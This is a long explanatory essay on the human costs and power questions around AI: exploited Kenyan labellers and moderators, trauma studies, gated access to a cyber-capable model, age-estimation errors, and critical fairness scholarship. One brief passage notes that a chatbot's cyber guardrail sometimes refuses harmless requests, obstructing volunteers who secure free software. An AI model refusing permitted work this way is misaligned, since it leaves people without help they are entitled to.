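Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes how OpenAI obtained labels of toxic text for ChatGPT. The earlier model GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Cleaning that text by hand would have taken even hundreds of people decades. From November 2021, OpenAI instead sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama, whose employees in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech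 and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could block toxic answers and help remove toxic text from future training data.

About three dozen people did this work. Perrigo interviewed four of them and examined payslips and internal documents, but Sama disputed parts of the account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
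| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare, and two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read about on the job. The most junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times the workers' hourly take-home pay. Sama said this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

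Higher wages would have cost OpenAI little. The company valued the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Even if every worker had taken home $2 an hour, doubling their pay would have added only about $24,000, before any extra tax. Lighter workloads would have cost more, because the same labels would have taken more hours.

It is harder to judge whether the workers agreed to the risk. They had accepted the job, and OpenAI said it had understood that they could opt out of any work without penalty. But they depended on the income. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, after a separate project in which OpenAI asked for sexual and violent images, some illegal. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the labellers then moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus,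 and others lost their jobs. When managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the workers replied that they relied on the job to provide for their families.

In 2023, 150 African AI workers, including some labellers, voted to establish a union. TIME profiled one of them, Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the OpenAI project.

### Facebook moderators in court

The main court cases involve other Sama employees in Nairobi, who reviewed posts for Facebook. Moderators see similar material, often as images and video, and usually have about 10 to 30 seconds to decide, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that a group of 185 followed in March 2023, alleging inadequate pay, damage to their mental health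 and a blacklist that kept them out of jobs with Meta's next contractor. They want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support.

Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it had no activities in the country and didn't employ the moderators directly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, so outsourcing the work doesn't by itself prevent Meta from being sued there. But the judges refused to uphold an order that would have kept the moderators on salary until the case ended. DW reported that a lower court had already found that Meta's conduct over unpaid wages was not contempt of court.

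Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings. The victory announced in April by allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* (2026) was an order for a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. One of the moderators said that they were receiving no mental health care and that most of them were getting worse. The case returned to court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the claims are not yet established.

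More than four years after the first suit, the moderators still don't know whether anyone owes them compensation. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that workers currently have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their labour stands back. Contractors also depend on their clients. In April 2026, Sama said it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract. By then, Sama was labelling data for Meta, not moderating content.

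### How much harm does the work do?

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of moderators. An international group, recruited mainly from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, answered questionnaires. The researchers also interviewed a small American group and compared it with technology support workers and data labellers who didn't expect distressing material. The questionnaires screened for depression and for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks and intrusive memories.

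| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | No interview | 1 person | Nobody |

The interviews suggest that the questionnaires overstate how many moderators have PTSD. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold, but only one met the full criteria in an interview. Some comparison workers also scored above the threshold, although only one of the 26 had seen anything at work that could count as traumatic.

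In interviewers' assessments, the moderators still had much more severe PTSD symptoms on average than the comparison workers and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is very uncertain because, in samples this small, it probably reflects about six moderators and one comparison worker with a disorder. The study also can't prove that moderation caused the difference. It may overstate the harm if distressed moderators were more likely to volunteer, or understate it if those hurt most by the job had already quit.

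Some of the harm looks avoidable. In the international sample, people who spent more hours a day on distressing content didn't have significantly worse symptoms, but those who found their intrusive memories more distressing did. Moderators who rated their workplace culture poorly were more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, supportive teams and training in how to cope. Limits could still help despite their finding about hours, because reviewing spam for an hour is very different from reviewing child abuse material for an hour, and workers could only estimate their time.

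Pay also varies far more than measured distress. About the same share of the international and American moderators had probable PTSD, but 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000. Living costs explain part of this difference in pay.

### Can AI-generated labels spare people?

Developers can now have a language model do much of the labelling, which can greatly reduce people's exposure to harmful text. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, people write principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas had a language model label seven million responses. At 250 passages a shift, the fastest pace that Sama's workers described, people would have needed 28,000 shifts to label them.

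However, automation doesn't reduce everyone's exposure equally. *Locating Risk* (2025) warns that as software takes over routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive cases. Suppose ten workers each read 200 passages a day, 20 of them graphic. A model then takes over most of the work and leaves one person with 200 difficult passages a day, 100 of them graphic. Total exposure has halved, from 200 graphic passages a day to 100, but the remaining worker sees five times as many as before and the other nine need new jobs. A developer could instead share the 100 graphic passages among all ten workers, so each reads ten a day.

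People also still do red-teaming, trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that developers can fix it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) explains that red-teamers role-play with the model and help to create disturbing content as well as reviewing it. This may bring different risks to their mental health than reviewing alone.

The work of making AI systems safe can fall hardest on the groups it is supposed to protect, because they often recognise harms that other raters miss. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea to get chatbots to express the common prejudice that such graduates are inferior. The participants used their experience of discrimination to expose bias effectively. They also reported stress and negative thoughts about their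 group, though many felt empowered by protecting others.

Kim and colleagues took more care over consent than Sama did, by its workers' account. They warned applicants about offensive content, excluded seven who showed signs of trauma, and paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. The small model that Rastogi and colleagues tested was poor at imitating raters from particular groups, which suggests that few developers could replace such participants with a model yet.

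AI feedback will probably reduce total human exposure to harmful content, but it doesn't excuse developers from protecting the people who still do the labelling. It also doesn't help people harmed by earlier labelling.

### Who gets a model that is good at hacking?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Given a target, the model could find a software flaw and write a working attack without further help. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major web browser and operating system. The British government, after its own tests, called the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had previously assessed.

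Software companies can use the same ability to find flaws in their own products first. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and expanded that access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| Early April | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
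| By 20 April | Several large American banks, but no European financial institution that senior European sources knew of |
| 2 June | Expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Launch of two models of the same class, with safeguards against misuse |

CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that some banks without access to Mythos questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have access, for fair competition and to prevent misuse, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. But Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, thought it right to limit access for now, even though his bank was among those trying to get it.

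Hospitals and water companies may have had more to lose than banks. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that power, water and healthcare were not part of the original launch and joined only in June. Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, so outsiders can't easily check who was still missing.

The best argument for restricting access to a model is that it can protect even the organisations it excludes. Suppose that under restriction, a small hospital faces a 2% chance of a serious attack this year. If everyone could use the model, including criminals, the risk would rise to 6%. A hospital with skilled staff could use the model to find and repair its own security flaws, which might bring the risk down to 3%. Both kinds of hospital are safer under restriction, and the one without skilled staff gains more.

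The argument for restricting access fails if attackers already have an equally good model. The hospital would then face a 6% risk under restriction, while a hospital with skilled staff could halve that risk if it had access to the restricted model. Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. A short restriction is therefore easier to justify than a long one, provided defenders use the time well.

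Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the project's roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits. But partners can't repair a hospital's custom software for it, and organisations that are slow to update may be in more danger after a flaw becomes public. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that researchers by convention disclose a flaw after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available if the software's makers produce one sooner.

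Anthropic required the organisations joining the programme in June to meet its security standards. This makes sense, since a thief could steal access from a careless partner, but it may also exclude the organisations with the weakest defences. Nobody asked the excluded organisations for their consent. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, so people outside the programme got lessons and patches but not the model. Helping an excluded hospital install updates, or scanning its software for it, would compensate it without giving it a tool it couldn't keep safe.

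OpenAI also gives some users more access than others. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Like other guardrails, this one can allow harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. When it refuses a harmless request, the person it hinders may be a volunteer trying to secure free software that millions of people use.

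### When a chatbot mistakes an adult for a child

Age checks are meant to protect children from sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and other dangers, but adults have to prove that they aren't children. Some services estimate a person's age from a selfie, using a program trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The estimate is often wrong by several years because people age at different speeds and because lighting and image quality vary.

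Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, which makes the average error about 3.2 years. The service can let in everyone who appears at least 18, or it can leave a safety margin by requiring further proof from anyone who appears under 25.

| Real age and mistake | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16, passes as an adult | 31% | 1% |
| 20, has to give further proof | 31% | 89% |
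| 30, has to give further proof | 0.1% | 11% |

The margin protects children much better, but nearly all 20-year-olds fail the higher cut-off. If the program is less accurate for one group, more of that group's children pass and more of its adults fail. If the errors in its age estimates had a standard deviation of five years, 3.6% of the group's 16-year-olds would pass the cut-off and 16% of its 30-year-olds would fail it.

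In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of six age-estimation programs, using about 11.5 million photographs from government sources such as visa applications and police records. On a common set of photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. But errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and accuracy also varied with age and region of birth. A service that used the same cut-off for everyone could therefore protect girls less well than boys and inconvenience more women than men. The effect depends on the program, since one that usually overestimates age lets more children through and one that usually underestimates it stops more adults.

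In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates ChatGPT users' ages from behavioural and account signals, such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Users classified as minors get a version that restricts graphic violence and sexual or violent role-play, among other things. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document.

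For most adults, taking a selfie to prove their age is a minor burden in return for protecting children. The burden is larger for those who don't want to give a company their photograph, and they get nothing for the loss of privacy. Age estimates based on faces can also be wrong, so a woman whose age the program underestimates may need an identity document when a man of the same age would not. Without one, she may remain in the children's version for years.

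## What changes when harm is studied as a question of power?

A more accurate age estimator would leave fewer women stuck in the children's version of a chatbot. But the company would still decide who must prove their age, which documents to accept and whether anyone can appeal. Critical scholars of power start with that control. They draw on history, sociology, Black studies and feminist theory to explain harm in terms of who controls a system, who is subject to it and which social hierarchies it serves.

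Researchers who study harm as a question of power often make four claims together: that living under someone else's control can itself be a harm, that institutions cause more of the damage than models do, that people who suffer a harm know things about it that benchmarks don't measure, and that sometimes the right remedy is not to build the system. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

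### Control as a harm

The computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power, instead of whether it is good or fair. A case in *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) shows how the answers can differ. The data company Palantir, working with the New Orleans police, tested software that helped select individuals and neighbourhoods for surveillance. The public had not approved it, and it disproportionately affected African Americans. An engineer could perhaps have removed the disproportion, but residents would still have lived under a system they hadn't been asked about and couldn't switch off.

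Philosophers call it domination when one party can interfere in another's life at will, without having to answer for it. For example, a manager might be able to read an employee's private messages whenever he likes. If he reads none for a year, a researcher who counts bad outcomes will find only a risk that he will start. Someone who thinks domination is a harm in itself would say that the employee is already worse off, because she has to watch what she writes and avoid displeasing him. An air traffic controller also has great power over a pilot, but has to follow public rules and answer for breaking them, so few people would call that domination.

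*Not all biases are bad*, an article on machine learning in radiology, comes close to this view. It argues that an algorithm is unjust if people use it for aims that undermine equal respect among patients, even if it has no technical bias. An algorithm may also be unjust if those in charge dismiss patients' concerns about it.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticize a definition common in fairness research, that an algorithm is fair if it doesn't discriminate between people of equal "merit". In practice, merit means usefulness for the decision-maker's goal. They think this definition makes some inequalities look legitimate. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes an example that fits their point. A bank's algorithm lends less often to members of a minority, but the difference disappears after an analyst controls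 for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority have less of each because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. The bank treats everyone fairly by the merit standard, yet its lending adds to the gap in wealth.

Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness definitions consider only how the algorithm treats people, not the rest of their lives, and that they compare groups but ignore differences within them. Suppose an employer hires 10 of the 100 applicants from each of two groups by lottery, then switches to software that always picks the 10 from the richest families in each group. The two groups' hiring rates remain equal, but a poor applicant's chance of being hired falls from 10% to zero.

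They propose two other ways to judge an algorithm. One is to measure its causal effect on inequality. The other concerns the distribution of power, and *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises it as asking what distribution of power and welfare could rationalise a decision, or determine who gets to make it. A simple version works backwards from the decision. Assume that whoever chose rule $d$ was maximising

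$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i(d)$$

where $u_i(d)$ is the welfare of person or organisation $i$ under the rule and $w_i$ is how much that welfare counts. If refusing a loan saves a bank $50 and costs the applicant $400, and the bank's own weight is 1, refusal makes sense only if the applicant's weight is below 0.125. The rule treats a dollar to the applicant as worth less than an eighth of a dollar to the bank.

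Weights of this kind make it possible to discuss power with numbers. They don't prove that anyone did wrong, since a bank that made every such loan might fail. They also miss domination, because a benevolent dictator could give everyone equal weight and still allow them no say. Studying power therefore also requires asking, as Abebe and Kasy (2021) do in slides with nearly the same title, who has the power to pick an algorithm's objective.

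### Models and institutions

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language technology. Nearly all looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked at its training data. Few examined earlier choices, such as which task to automate or how to instruct the people who label examples. Allocative harm was a motive in 30 of the papers, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

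Blodgett and colleagues use African American English to show what such papers leave out. Toxicity classifiers that mistake this dialect for abuse repeat an old prejudice that it is bad English, and that prejudice also harms its speakers at school, when they look for housing and when they testify in court. They retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee working on speech recognition for Siri. When he asked about African American English, his boss told him that Apple's products were for the "premium market". Blodgett and colleagues reply that few speakers of the dialect belong to the premium market because American institutions long denied Black people the chance to build wealth. If they are right, the shortage of the dialect that an engineer finds in a dataset is the end result of that history. One anecdote can't establish how often companies reason like this,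 but it shows a cause that no test of the finished model would reveal.

A health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients because it predicted what patients would cost, and spending on Black patients was lower than their illnesses warranted. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this design to health systems wanting value for money when they chose software. But Obermeyer's team, which exposed the problem, showed that predicting health instead of cost greatly reduced the disparity. So engineers can partly repair a harm that an institution caused. Blodgett and colleagues say that technical remedies will be incomplete until people dismantle the conditions behind the harms, which is easier to defend than saying that such remedies are useless.

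The share of the blame that belongs to institutions is also hard to measure, because technical and institutional causes have no common unit and the answer varies by case. Pedestrian detectors probably miss children mostly because children take up few pixels in an image, but people still decided which images to collect and which error rates were acceptable.

According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane holds that statistical bias often reflects a real pattern of unequal treatment, so there may be no single correct pattern for an engineer to restore. She thinks that ignoring, removing and reproducing the bias are all choices based on values, and that data scientists shouldn't make them alone. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be fair is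 misguided, because their statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. That seems too strong for pretrial detention, where a false positive leads directly to a night in jail if the court follows the score. It is more plausible where a teacher or doctor can overrule the algorithm and often does.

### Knowledge from the people at risk

Mohamed and colleagues borrow the idea of "reverse tutelage" from the history of empire. Colonial powers imposed their rule on other peoples but also learned from them, often through their resistance. In the same way, the people on whom companies use AI could teach those who build it. In their example, affected users exposed the limitations of a toxicity classifier, and its developers then documented improvements in later versions. The evidence is modest, but it agrees with the Korean red-teaming study, in which graduates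 of regional universities were good at exposing prejudice against themselves.

Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025), in *Rethinking AI Safety*, apply the idea to safety. People who write about AI safety often compare it with road safety, usually citing seat belts, car design and traffic law. Becerra Sandoval and Jing choose other cases, including the Pan-American Highway system, the Green Book and La Virgen del Carmen, the patron saint of transport workers. They describe safety as something people feel and practise, and say it depends on social, cultural, economic and political conditions as well as on a system's features. They argue that where official measures fall short, the people who live with the danger have the knowledge to design their own tools.

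The Green Book, a guide for Black motorists in the segregated United States, listed hotels, restaurants and petrol stations that would serve them. Black travellers knew that they might be in danger if they stopped for the night in the wrong town, which an engineer could not have learned by crash-testing cars. A present-day equivalent for AI might be a list, kept by Hausa speakers, of poisonous local products that chatbots describe as safe. Chordia and colleagues (2025) study a current example outside AI, a neighbourhood social work programme that they connect with efforts to replace oppressive systems with community-based ones.

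The Green Book also shows the weakness of community-based safety. It helped Black drivers avoid hostile hotels, but it couldn't make those hotels admit them, and Black people had to do the work of compiling it. Federal law banned such segregation in 1964. Similarly, a company could praise Hausa speakers for their list and never repair the chatbot. La Virgen del Carmen raises a different problem. A bus driver who trusts in her protection may feel safer on a mountain road that is as dangerous as ever. That feeling matters, but an evaluator shouldn't count it as a reduction in crashes.

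Personal experience of harm has limits as evidence too. A woman refused a loan doesn't know how the bank treated other applicants, so she can't tell from her own case whether it discriminates. Latanya Sweeney had to compare many searches to show the bias in advertisements about arrests. Nobody has experienced a loss of control over a highly capable AI system. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against "speaking for the oppressed" and against dividing the world simply into the powerful and the oppressed. Members of one group may disagree with each other, as the raters of chatbot conversations did, and a company can usually find someone who approves of its plans.

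### Accurate face recognition

Blodgett and colleagues report the criticism that when fairness researchers offer better data or better models, they take it for granted that the system should exist and leave that decision to the people who build it. This criticism leads to the most radical of the four claims, that someone who studies power may decide that nobody should build the system.

Face recognition is the best-known test of this idea. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru examined three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They wrote that the disparities needed urgent attention if companies were to build fair products. Nabil Hassein, a Black programmer, had already objected to that goal in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*.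 He saw no reason to help the police and other state agencies recognise and watch Black people more reliably.

A hypothetical town illustrates what each side has noticed. Groups A and B have 10,000 people each. Most police cameras are in B's streets, so they scan each person in B ten times a week and each person in A twice. For people in A, the software makes a correct identification on 90% of scans and a false match to someone on a wanted list once in 10,000 scans. For people in B, the rates are 60% and once in 1,000. Engineers then improve the software until it works as well for B as for A.

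| Per week | A | B, old software | B, improved software | B, improved software and A's number of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per person | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Correct identifications per person | 1.8 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 |
| False alarms in the whole group | 2 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Equal accuracy spares B 90 false alarms a week, which is a large benefit because a false alarm can lead to an arrest. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) note several documented cases of wrongful arrest based on faulty face recognition alone, and the vast majority of the people arrested were Black. But the police now also record each person in B nine times a week instead of six, and the gap between the groups has grown from 4.2 sightings to 7.2. Equal accuracy can therefore increase surveillance of the group it was meant to help, as Hassein argued. Whether B is better off overall depends on what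 the police do with the records.

The last column shows the effect of removing most of the cameras from B's streets, an option that a test of the software alone can't reveal. This reduces both surveillance and false alarms, but the police will also find fewer people they have good reason to look for. A ban would reduce both to zero, but the police would find even fewer of those people. Choosing between these options requires a judgment about policing as well as about software.

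Accuracy tests can sometimes support the case for refusal. Campaigners against police use of face recognition have often cited its higher error rates for darker skin. San Francisco barred its own police from using the technology in 2019. However, improvements in the software weaken any argument for a ban that rests on errors, while they strengthen Hassein's.

### Fair detention

In 2018, Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued that the debate about making courts' risk scores fair starts too late. They wanted researchers to use data to find out what drives crime and what would reduce it, instead of ranking defendants by how dangerous they are.

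A court can't learn from a risk prediction what would lower the risk. Suppose one defendant has a 50% chance of missing his hearing and another has a 40% chance, because she has nobody to look after her children. Offering childcare and transport would lower his risk to 45% and hers to 10%. Even a perfectly accurate and calibrated score would rank him above her for detention, and it wouldn't show that the court could lower her risk by 30 percentage points without jailing her.

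*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) uses a historical case to warn that reforming a system can protect it. The case comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who studied the Truman administration's efforts to protect Black Americans from white mobs. The administration promised a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made state violence look legitimate as long as officials followed procedure, and the policy goal shifted from ending violence to modernising the police. Many reformers could then criticise only how fairly the state searched, arrested and imprisoned people. Chen worries that campaigners will similarly end up with only audits and risk reports while companies keep collecting data and weakening workers.

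Chen wrote about the word "safety", but his warning applies at least as well to "fairness". A court that equalises its false positive rates administers detention better, but it hasn't addressed whether it should detain so many people. The Truman story is only an analogy, though, not direct evidence about AI. Criticism of unfairness can also lead people to question a whole practice. More than 100 civil rights organisations jointly opposed pretrial risk scores in 2018, partly because of racial disparities that researchers had measured.

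Judges jailed people before trial long before computers existed, so refusing a score doesn't by itself free anyone. If a county abandons its score and its judges then detain more people, or detain them less fairly, the refusal has made things worse. Anyone arguing for refusal therefore has to compare the system with what would replace it. If the replacement is childcare and transport, the comparison might favor refusal, but a county would have to try them to find out.

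Some opponents of prisons are open to using AI. Wang and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which aim to repair harm without punishment, and held a group session with six of them. They are now turning the practitioners' values into a test for language models. The test includes whether a model recognises when existing channels, such as the criminal legal system, do more harm. The team plans to pick the simplest model that meets the community's needs. It hasn't reported any model's scores, so the test's practical value is still unknown.

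### Who stands for humanity?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro examine power in safety research itself. They rely on the Caribbean theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued in a 2003 essay that Western thought mistakes one kind of human being for all of humanity. She calls this white, Western, bourgeois figure Man.

Wynter's argument, as Silva and Oduro present it, is partly historical. Traditional societies defined the human by contrast with something beyond it, such as ancestors, gods or God. Secular Europe defined the human by reason instead. It needed a new contrast, so it classed Black and Indigenous peoples as less than human. Europeans used that division to justify slavery and colonial rule, and to dismiss what those peoples knew. Wynter says that Man, the European model of the human, has since been "overrepresented", so that his well-being is treated as everyone's. A plan to save humanity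 can then leave out most people without anyone noticing.

Silva and Oduro study the narrow sense of AI safety as a question of power. They argue that its scope defines who counts as human, because it determines whose suffering is treated as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They derived three predictions from this argument. First, research on racial harm would stay out of the venues where safety researchers publish. Second, safety researchers would rely on measurements of models instead of evidence from people and deployed systems. Third, papers would describe racial harm as bias even where a safety measure had caused it, as when a toxicity filter silences speakers of African American English. They also named results that would have refuted each prediction. All three held in their sample, in which safety papers almost never mention race.

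Silva and Oduro's results are consistent with Wynter's explanation, but ordinary specialisation predicts much the same pattern, since earthquake engineers seldom publish on housing discrimination even if they care about it. Silva and Oduro also found that very few safety papers directly address catastrophic risk. If safety researchers neglect even the disasters that would strike what Wynter calls Man, they may simply prefer to write about how models work internally, whoever the victims would be. A better test would describe harms of equal size and probability to safety researchers, change only which group suffers, and see which harms they call catastrophic.

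One direct reply to Wynter's argument is that human extinction would kill Black people too. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct all other issues "cease to even matter". That is true of extinction, but most dangers that safety researchers study would leave survivors, and it would matter who survived. Gradual harms can also be vast. A system that caused 2,000 extra deaths a year in one minority for 25 years would kill five times as many people as a single accident that killed 10,000.

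The standard formula for risk would rank the slow harm above the accident if someone included the slow harm in the assessment. So one can agree with Silva and Oduro that safety assessments shouldn't leave out racial harm and still doubt Wynter's theory of Man. Her theory offers a possible reason why nobody includes the slow harm.

### Eugenics and the origins of safety research

Silva and Oduro support their reading with a much-disputed history. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced much of the thinking behind AI safety to seven overlapping movements they call the "TESCREAL bundle" (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). They argue that followers of most of these movements hope for a superintelligent machine that could create a paradise, and fear that it could instead destroy humanity. Gebru and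 Torres see the bundle as a second wave of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, because it inherits the earlier movement's ideas about IQ and the ranking of minds.

Parts of this lineage are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Critics object to the bundling. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that attacks on TESCREAL resemble a conspiracy theory and overlook futurists on the left. The label also covers both people racing to build superintelligence and people campaigning to stop it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the calls for a halt, but say the threat of apocalypse has driven members of the bundle to try to build the technology first, a description that fits some members better than others.

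Even if the history is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that fears of uncontrollable machines are mistaken. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Fairness researchers use it routinely, and his politics don't make their correlations wrong. Bostrom's argument about uncontrollable machines doesn't depend on a belief that some human groups are more intelligent than others, so a critic has to challenge its actual premises.

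The history of ranking minds is more relevant to values. Whether a future of superhuman minds would be a paradise, and how much present suffering it could justify, depends on what one thinks makes a life worth having. People who inherited the habit of ranking minds might answer these questions badly without realising it. Knowing where this habit came from is a reason to check their answers and to ask who set an organisation's priorities, but only an actual error would show that the answers are wrong.

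### Can power explain everything?

Accounts of power can come close to fitting every possible result, and a theory that does so explains nothing. For example, a critic can call it exclusion when software fails to recognise Black faces and surveillance when it succeeds. An engineer might reasonably ask what result would satisfy the critic.

The complaint that face recognition fails some people is compatible with the complaint that it exposes them to surveillance, because the two concern different uses. A person may want the convenience of a phone that recognises her face and still object to a police camera that does so, since it may take away her privacy. We can therefore predict that better recognition helps people where they control its use and hurts them where others use it to watch them. It would count against this prediction if residents of heavily watched streets could inspect and delete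 the police records but reported no less fear of the cameras. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to find out whether a language system shifts power towards oppressive institutions or away from them. That question is testable too, but only if researchers specify in advance which institutions they mean and what would count as a shift.

A practical objection is that studying harm as a question of power gives no threshold for action, because almost every useful technology gives somebody more power. Better cancer software gives more power to the hospital that owns it, and no sensible regulator would ban it for that reason. A court that compares harms can at least state a rule, such as detaining people whose risk of violence is above 30%.

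That figure also depends on a moral choice, so the method of comparing harms is less objective than it looks. A concern with domination can also supply thresholds. For example, a city could forbid its agencies to use any system on people who cannot find out about it, challenge its decisions or campaign for its removal. The software in New Orleans would probably have failed this test however accurate it was. But a self-driving car that fails to detect children could pass, since people may have every right to complain about it, so a regulator would also need a limit on harm. Some safety researchers also worry about AI concentrating power among a few people, and for them the limits on domination and harm might overlap.

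Others reject the politics behind much of this scholarship. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias. In its example, some people consider a bank biased because its lending adds to racial inequality, while others see no bias because the bank predicts repayment accurately. If both views are reasonable, a government that writes the egalitarian one into law imposes it on citizens who disagree. But a government that lets the bank define fairness as accurate prediction also favours one of the two views, the one that suits the bank.

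## Does concern about catastrophe draw effort away from present harm?

Many critics of AI companies think that fear of a future catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems are hurting now. Some of those who fear a catastrophe think a danger to everyone should come first. Both arguments depend on the claim that the two kinds of work compete, which researchers can partly test.

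### How the dispute became public

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained in *Nature* in 2016, before ChatGPT, that concern about catastrophe draws effort away from present harm. The dispute grew more bitter in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, parted ways with the company. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* explains that Gebru and Google had clashed over a paper she co-wrote on the problems of large language models, including their tendency to produce harmful or misleading text. Accounts differ on whether she left or Google fired her.

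Two public statements in 2023 brought the fear of catastrophe to a much wider audience. In March, an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk called for a pause in training the most capable models. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Nature*'s editors replied in June that people should stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. In October, Joy Buolamwini objected that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention.

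That same year, *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, about the risks that Gebru's paper described. He answered that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (quoted in Silva and Oduro). Fellows of the Center for AI Safety replied more mildly to the critics that people can worry about catastrophe and still talk about present harms.

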